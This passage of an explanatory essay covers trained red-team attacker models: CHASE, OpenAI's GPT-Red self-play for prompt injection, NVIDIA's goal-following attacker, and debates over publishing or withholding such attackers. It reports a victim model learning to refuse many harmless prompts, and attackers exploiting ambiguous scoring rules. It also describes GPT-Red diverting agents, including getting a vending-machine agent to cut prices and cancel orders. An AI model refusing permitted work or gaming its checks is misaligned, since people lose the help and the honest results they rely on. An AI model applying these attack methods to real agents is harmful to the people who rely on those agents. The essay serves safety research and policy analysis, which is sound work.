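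The victim learned, in part, to refuse more. The paper's abstract reports no refusals of benign prompts, but that result comes from 100 everyday requests in the same collection that supplied the harmless training examples. XSTest is a better test because its safe prompts resemble dangerous ones. The victim answered 111 of the 250 safe prompts (44.4%).

Markasserithodi and colleagues don't give the original model's score. For the same Llama model, Paulus and colleagues measured 84.4% and Liu and colleagues measured 92.4%, so CHASE probably lowered the score by at least 40 percentage points. The victim's score on a general conversation test also fell, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, with the largest drops in subjects that need reasoning.

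The victim answered 96% of harmless questions about public figures but only 8% of those set in games or stories. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the refusals are acceptable because they are concentrated on fiction and role play, which attackers often use as a disguise. But the victim also answered only 24% of harmless prompts with figurative language and 44% of those with words that have a second, harmless meaning, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and neither category is fiction. Hand-written role-play attacks still succeeded 27.8% of the time, despite the refusals.

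Two further cycles brought the total reduction in the average score to 66.1% and then 76.0%. Markasserithodi and colleagues report no XSTest results for these later victims, so some of the additional safety could come from refusing harmless requests even more often.

### GPT-Red: self-play at production scale

OpenAI's GPT-Red, which the company keeps internal, trains mainly on prompt injection. It plants instructions meant to divert victim agents from tasks such as searching documents or writing code. The victim should ignore the planted instruction and finish its task, so a correct response is easier to define than it is for a medical question or a request for an insulting poem. A victim that refuses to work earns no reward.

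Wallace and colleagues describe the training in seven steps.

1. The training program picks a task and a victim.
2. It picks a place where the attacker may write, such as the body of one email, and a goal, such as making the victim leak a simulated secret.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the victim, reads the results and revises them. It then submits one final attack, and the practice attempts are discarded.
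4. Automatic checks reject invalid attacks, which earn a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts a valid attack and lets the victim continue its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the victim for resisting and completing the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Without these checks, an attacker could win by changing things that a real adversary can't reach. Someone who controls a web page can change its text, for example, but not how the victim's search tool works. Ordinary programs check some of the rules, such as length and format, and language models check others. Even so, some attackers learned to exploit ambiguous instructions, so that a reasonable reply counted as a violation.

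GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. Self-play doesn't need this scale, since CHASE, one of the smaller projects above, ran on a single graphics processor.

#### Why GPT-Red needed several victims

In early runs with one victim, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then used many victims that resisted different attacks. No single trick worked on all of them, so the attacker had to probe each one for its weaknesses. *TriPlay-RL* also reports that training against several victims made its attacker more successful on all three test models.

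To check whether the attacker was adapting, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine fixed victims, then tried the attacks it found against each victim on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the other victims, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. Copying a list of such attacks is less useful, but anyone with the attacker itself could use it to look for new ones.

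GPT-Red also did well in settings it hadn't trained on. OpenAI recreated scenarios from a public competition in which people had attacked AI agents, using GPT-5.1 as the victim. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers, according to the web page for Wallace and colleagues' paper. Practice on the victim explains part of this lead. GPT-5.5, without special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human testers with a single attempt and did much better when it could test its attacks first. People may also find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

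In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then attacked the real agent and got it to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

#### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. One version, GPT-5.6 Sol, then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. In a direct injection, the attack is in a message to the model and conflicts with higher-priority instructions. Indirect injections are hidden in material the model reads while working, and GPT-Red's success rate with these in the recreated competition was below 4%.

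In harder tests, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole datasets and one type of task, agentic coding, from training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks.

GPT-Red could revise its attacks on GPT-5.6, but it had not trained against that model. Yin and colleagues' attacker, which trained directly against GPT-5.6-Terra, had the 45% success rate mentioned earlier. The two results come from different versions of GPT-5.6 and different tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but the 0.05% figure doesn't apply to prompt injection in general.

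OpenAI also tested for over-refusal and reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected, but its web page gives no figures. According to the page, OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.3, but the paper gives GPT-5.2 as the starting point.

#### Separate training on harmful requests

In a separate set of exercises, GPT-Red also trained to draw out harmful replies. The attacker gets a forbidden goal and must steer a conversation towards it in one or more messages. A judge scores how close the victim's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. Training rewards the attacker for raising this score, and the victim for lowering it by refusing or giving a safe answer.

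Two filters keep the attacker from winning too easily. One rejects attacks that already contain the harmful information and only ask the victim to translate or rephrase it, since the user would learn nothing new from the reply. The other rejects attacks that don't look like plausible conversations.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on such requests, on attacks spread over several messages and on images. They conclude that it made GPT-5.6 highly robust to prompt injections "and other types of attacks", but all the robustness results they report for the model concern prompt injection. They don't show how much better it became at refusing to provide the insults, sexual content and help with crime that earlier attackers were built to elicit.

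## Publishing or withholding attacker models

OpenAI published a long paper about GPT-Red but kept the model inside the company. Everyone who trains an attacker faces a similar choice about whether to publish the method, the training code, the prompts that worked or the attacker itself. A method helps only readers with the skill and computing power to apply it, whereas anyone who can run a trained attacker can start producing new prompts at once.

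### The developer's head start

Perez and colleagues compared developers with outside adversaries in 2022. An adversary needs only one success and may want a kind of harm that the developer never thought to test for. For example, a classifier trained on hate speech won't detect misinformation, so an attacker model rewarded by that classifier isn't trained to elicit it. The adversary can also reuse attacks that worked on other models. Attacks that fail on the new model can still serve as training data, so the adversary doesn't have to start from nothing.

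Developers have advantages too. Companies limit how fast outsiders can query their models, and they can lift the limit for outsiders who are helping them. A developer can also inspect its model's weights and use the model to attack itself, as Perez and colleagues did with Gopher. They expected a model to be good at finding problems in a copy of itself. In one case, the attacking copy asked about an organisation whose email address the target copy had memorised. Outsiders also know little about how a commercial model was built. Perez and colleagues doubted that this secrecy would protect the model much, since an adversary can develop attacks on a similar one.

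A developer loses most of these advantages by letting people download the model. Outsiders can then query it without limit, study its weights and train a copy of it as an attacker. The developer keeps only the chance to repair failures before release, which Perez and colleagues considered the most important advantage.

Publishing a trained attacker reduces this head start more for some developers than for others. The group that trained it may already have repaired its own model. Other developers get the attacker at the same time as their adversaries, who can use it before those developers finish safety fine-tuning.

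### What researchers have released

DeepMind never released Gopher, so the first trained attacker stayed inside the company. Later in 2022, Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks written by people, along with the testers' instructions and the statistical methods. The researchers hoped this would help developers agree on shared norms and technical standards. A fixed collection like this is among the safer things to publish, because developers can train on every item in it and it can't produce new attacks.

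University groups, including Hong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, have often published their training code, which has already led to corrections. Kwon and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' code to show that the GFlowNet attacker lacked variety. Lee and colleagues had earlier rerun the novelty method and found that it failed against some safety-tuned victim models.

Code is less dangerous than a trained attacker, but for these small models, training an attacker from the code takes only a day or two of computing. Trained attackers also pass between research groups. Kwon and colleagues, for example, tested Jailbreak-R1, which came from another group.

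A single project can also produce both something worth sharing and something worth withholding. Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEAS*, trained an attacker and a victim over three rounds. The victim became about as safe as GPT-4, while the attacker's success rate against advanced models rose markedly. They also contributed a safety dataset, which other developers can use for training without the attacker.

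Before GPT-Red, OpenAI published its methods. In 2024, it presented Beutel and colleagues' training method as new research and explained how a language model could generate goals for the attacker. But that attacker often didn't follow the goals it was given, so it would have been a poor tool for anyone with a particular purpose.

### An attacker that accepts new goals

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, April 2026) describes an attacker that is better at following such instructions. The group wanted a user to be able to describe any harmful behaviour in plain words, even one that no existing harm classifier covers, and receive prompts that elicit it.

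Their training has four stages.

1. A large language model reads a description of the goal. It writes specific examples of the goal, ways of disguising a request and a marking scheme for judging replies.
2. A program combines the examples and disguises into instructions for the attacker. There were 36,220 of these for training.
3. The attacker writes a prompt for each instruction, the victim replies, and a judge applies the marking scheme.
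4. The attacker earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and loses 0.2 if its output contains no readable attack. Reinforcement learning then updates it.

The 15 training goals include insults, threats, slurs, bullying and sexually explicit text. Padmakumar and colleagues held back six other goals for testing, all related to computer code. Three were malware, code for taking over a web server, and control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal. The other three were references to software packages that don't exist, each in a different programming language.

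Training raised the attacker's success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the training goals, and from 20.87% to 29.35% on the six unfamiliar goals. Another version reached 37.8% on the unfamiliar goals, but 29.35% is the fairer estimate because Padmakumar and colleagues chose the first version only by its results on familiar goals.

The two sets of results also come from different judges. For the training goals, a larger model applied the same kind of marking scheme that had supplied the rewards, so some of the rise to 85% may come from learning what scores well under that scheme. For the unfamiliar goals, the judges were detection programs from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The smaller improvement on these goals is more convincing because the attacker had never trained on the programs' verdicts.

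It's still unclear how much the attacker learned about overcoming refusals. Three of the six unfamiliar goals involve mistakes that no safety training was stopping the model from making, such as naming a nonexistent package. That mistake can be dangerous, because a criminal could publish malicious software under the invented name. Success on a few goals was zero both before and after training, because the large model had changed the goal so much while writing instructions that the attacker was pursuing something the detector didn't look for. For some unfamiliar goals, success peaked early and then declined while success on the familiar ones was still rising.

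The decision whether to publish matters more for this attacker for two other reasons. First, earlier attackers mostly searched for any reply that a classifier would label harmful, which suits a developer better than a criminal, who usually wants something specific. This attacker takes instructions, so it is useful to both. Second, it was trained from Qwen3-8B, an ordinary downloadable model that had been through safety training. Such training evidently doesn't prevent people from turning a model into an attacker, so they don't need to find an uncensored model first.

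Padmakumar and colleagues tested the attacker only against Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, so its danger to commercial models is unknown. Its defensive benefit is also unknown, because they left safety fine-tuning on the attacker's prompts to future work.

The paper acknowledges that its methods can be used for both defence and misuse, but argues that, on balance, knowing about the methods and having access to the tools will make deployed models less vulnerable. Its appendix lists the software and models used but offers no trained attacker for download. Since all the listed models and programs are public, withholding the attacker would mainly delay misuse by the time an adversary needs to train another one.

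### Why OpenAI kept GPT-Red

On 15 July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red and said the model would remain separate from those the company deploys. According to the announcement, this keeps the malicious capabilities that OpenAI deliberately trained into GPT-Red "out of the hands of adversarial actors", while OpenAI's products still benefit from the model's attacks.

The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* describes the company as considering GPT-Red too dangerous to let anyone else near it, but that is the outlet's wording. OpenAI does not say in its own explanation how much damage a release would do.

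The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports about harm from AI. Its entry *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing* classes GPT-Red as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an incident, because nobody had reported any harm. An AI system wrote the entry from press coverage, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view, so the entry adds no independent assessment of the risk.

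Withholding GPT-Red probably slows adversaries down, because few others could afford the computation that went into it. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the paper's lead authors, told reporters that training such an attacker was "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do", according to The Next Web. The argument for secrecy is weaker for small attackers, because readers of the papers describing them can train similar ones cheaply.

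Withholding the attacker doesn't keep its discoveries private, however. During training, GPT-Red found a new type of attack in which planted text imitates the victim's reasoning. Wallace and colleagues note that another group discovered the same type at about the same time. Their paper also prints examples of GPT-Red's attacks alongside the replies of older models and GPT-5.6, which help readers understand what the attacker does. The examples appeared after OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to resist such attacks, but other companies' models had no such preparation.

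### Who could check the results, and who could use them

The argument for withholding an attacker model depends on its ability to adapt, which a list of prompts lacks. GPT-Red tailors its attacks to each victim, so an adversary who had it could use it against every new agent that any company puts on the market, and repairs would lag behind. When OpenAI announced GPT-Red, it had already disclosed the flaws in the office vending machine, but the new safeguards were still being tested. The harm from each failure may also grow. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) quotes GPT-Red's co-creator Nikhil Kandpal as saying that "the blast radius also grows" as models act more independently.

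Small developers have the strongest case for publishing attacker models. A company that builds an email assistant on a downloaded model faces the same prompt injections as OpenAI, but can't pay for a comparable attacker. GPT-Red's attacks have strengthened only OpenAI's models. Withholding it also benefits OpenAI commercially, since robustness is a selling point. OpenAI's stated reason may still be sincere, but outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

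Openness would also let others check OpenAI's results, though outsiders can already measure how well GPT-5.6 resists attacks without using GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 is on sale, so anyone can train their own attacker against it. Yin and colleagues did this in *Climbing the Hill* with the version called GPT-5.6-Terra, and their attacker succeeded in 45% of test cases.

Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that GPT-Red beats human testers by the reported margin, or find out which weaknesses it tends to miss. The figures for GPT-5.6 are also hard to interpret without the attacks behind them. Besides the rates of 0.05% and below 4% mentioned earlier, The Next Web gives a figure of just under 23% for GPT-Red's strongest attacks. All three can be true, but a company that wants to know which one best predicts the risk to its own agent would need to see the attacks, or have someone it trusts examine them.

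### How much an attacker adds to misuse

The risk from publishing an attacker model is only what it adds to an adversary's other options. For insults or sexual text, it adds very little, because people already circulate open-weight models with the safeguards removed, and downloading one is easier than using an attacker model to get such text from a commercial chatbot. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, studied how easily open models produce hateful content and pointed out that developers often rely on licences to forbid misuse but have no means of enforcing them.

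The calculation changes when the adversary needs a particular system. This can happen in at least three situations:

- The adversary wants help that weaker models can't give, such as with a difficult piece of malware. A closed model may be more capable than anything available for download.
- The chatbot has an audience. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers, an episode that Perez and colleagues use to open their paper. The same messages from a program on somebody's own computer would have reached nobody.
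- The system has access to other people's data or money. No downloaded model can substitute for a company's email agent if the aim is to read that company's email.

Prompt injection falls under the last of these, so OpenAI withheld the kind of attacker whose release would add the most risk. The small attackers whose code is public are mostly trained to elicit insults, crime advice and other text that people can get elsewhere.

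The added risk also depends on how well an adversary could do without training an attacker. On the six unfamiliar goals in Padmakumar and colleagues' tests, the untrained model already succeeded with 20.87% of its prompts. Suppose that every try had this chance, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in ten tries would be

$$1-(1-0.2087)^{10}\approx 90\%.$$

With the trained attacker's success rate of 29.35%, it would be 97%. An adversary would need 3.4 tries on average instead of 4.8, so training hardly matters to someone willing to try a few more times. Real tries aren't independent, and the average includes goals on which both versions always failed, but the calculation shows why a large increase in success rate can mean a small increase in danger.

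Help Net Security's May 2026 report *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* suggests that people can also attack some models successfully without training an attacker. It describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that picks known attack techniques from a library and combines them. One operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's open-weight model Llama Scout in about three hours, and 85% succeeded. The attacker was Kimi 2.5, a general-purpose model that Dreadnode hadn't trained to attack other models. Kimi also judged the replies, so the success rate is uncertain, but even half that rate would be enough for a patient adversary.

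Training the attacker seems to matter more against well-protected systems. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 try to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that neither had trained on. Both could work through the scenarios in any order and use what they learned in one on the others. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

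This is a problem for people who favour release, because the attackers that would be most useful to developers of well-protected models would also be the most useful to adversaries. An attacker that beats only weak models adds little to the risk of misuse, but it is also of little use to those developers.

### Evidence of real misuse

There seems to be no public case of a criminal using a trained attacker model to cause harm. Perez and colleagues (2022) and Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) discuss misuse as a possibility but cite no instance of it. One possible reason, suggested by AI companies' reports on abuse of their services, is that simpler methods can work. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign in which a state-backed group misused its model Claude. The operators got past the safeguards partly by pretending to do legitimate security testing, which takes no special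 training or software.

The lack of known cases is fairly weak evidence that misuse is rare. A company sees only the prompts that arrive at its service. If someone developed those prompts privately on a downloaded model, the company might not be able to tell that a machine wrote them. Help Net Security adds that automated testing by defenders looks much like an automated attack, and that tools for detecting either are still underdeveloped.

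The record of misuse so far is weaker evidence about the future than about the past, because until recently trained attackers were either too narrow to be useful for a specific crime or available only inside large companies. An attacker that accepts goals in plain words removes the first limit, and falling training costs may eventually let people outside those companies train their own.

### Telling the developer first

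Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a fix before they publish. Dreadnode's researchers did not do this with Meta's Llama Scout. Their paper reproduced some of the model's harmful replies word for word, including code for running malicious programs and steps for making chemicals. When Help Net Security asked, co-author Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda confirmed that he "had not coordinated disclosure with Meta prior to publication". Help Net Security's article includes no response from Meta.

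Dheekonda said the work was meant to raise awareness and demonstrate research. In his view, the techniques were already public, and the greater danger is that organisations fail to test their systems before adversaries do. He accepted that the agent makes attacks easier for people without scripting skills.

His argument is a reasonable defence of publishing the method. Advance notice would also have had limited value for an open-weight model, because Meta can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. But neither point is a reason to print the replies in full. A successful prompt is useful only to someone who runs it on a vulnerable model, whereas instructions for making a dangerous chemical are useful to anyone who can read them, even after every model has learned to refuse. The researchers could have supported their success rate by describing the replies or showing them to a few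 reviewers.

Researchers who want to warn a developer often have trouble doing so. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper writes that developers have inconsistent channels for receiving reports and grade the severity of each finding themselves, by rules that outsiders can't see. One company may treat a finding as an emergency while another barely notices it. Confidentiality agreements can then prevent the researcher from publishing the finding. Barton-Cooper, who draws partly on his own experience, argues that companies have an incentive to play down what outsiders find.

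Testing can also put the researcher at risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that OpenAI, Google and Meta reward people who report security flaws and offer some legal protection for security research, but not for research on whether a model produces harmful text. A company may suspend the account of someone who sends thousands of attack prompts, often with no formal way to appeal, and many researchers need the same account for other work. Only a relatively small group chosen by the companies has legal permission to run such tests.

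Trained attackers make this problem worse, because a person who tries twenty prompts by hand may go unnoticed, but training an attacker against a service will look like an assault on it. So independent researchers have good reason to train against downloadable models instead, and most of the published work has done this. As a result, deployed services get the least independent testing, even though misuse would matter most there.

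### Sexual content involving children

Testing whether a model will produce sexual material involving children can itself be a crime. Many countries forbid people to create or possess sexual images of children, including realistic images made by AI, and good intentions are not generally a defence. The usual cycle of attacking a model and then repairing it deliberately produces forbidden material and keeps a record of it. If the target is an image generator, each successful attack could be a separate offence. The law is less clear about text, because the main offences in Britain and the United States concern images, although obscenity laws can cover writing.

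In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether a model can generate these images. The amendment would protect only the testers that ministers name, so it would not cover an independent researcher, or a small company that downloads somebody else's attacker and runs it without advice.

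People who publish attackers or training code should take into account that the reward may cover child sexual exploitation. It is one of Llama Guard 2's eleven categories, so an attacker trained with that classifier as its reward can score for eliciting it unless the developer excludes the category. Even then, the victim model may produce such content, because it replies before the classifier scores anything. None of the 21 goals in Padmakumar and colleagues' experiments mentions children. According to Help Net Security, Dreadnode had still not finished its child safety tests in May 2026.

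### Access without release

A developer can let others use an attacker model without handing it over. GovAI's *Structured Access for Third Party Research* proposes this for powerful models in general. The developer would keep control of the model and give researchers only the access their work requires, for example through an online interface.

The most cautious way to share an attacker model would be through a testing service. A small company would submit its email assistant, OpenAI would run GPT-Red against it, and the company would receive only the successful attacks on its own system. OpenAI would have to verify that the customer owned the system, since otherwise anyone could use the service to find attacks on someone else's. It would also have to limit how many attacks each customer could collect. Prompts can serve as training data, as Perez and colleagues noted about failed attacks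 in 2022, and a customer with enough of them could train an imitation of GPT-Red.

OpenAI already has most of the arrangements that this would require. It gave outside laboratories secure access to early versions of GPT-5 so that they could assess the model's dangerous abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model that finds exploitable flaws in software, which the company offers to defenders through a trusted-access programme. That model could also do serious damage if misused, but OpenAI decided that vetting its users was a workable safeguard.

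The comparison with GPT-6 Cyber is inexact, because OpenAI trained that model to stay within the limits its users set, and software companies have decades of experience repairing the flaws it finds. A prompt injection may have no quick repair short of retraining the victim model, which a small company can't always do. Even so, a few independent laboratories could check GPT-Red's reported success rates by running it under supervision, at far less risk than publishing its weights.
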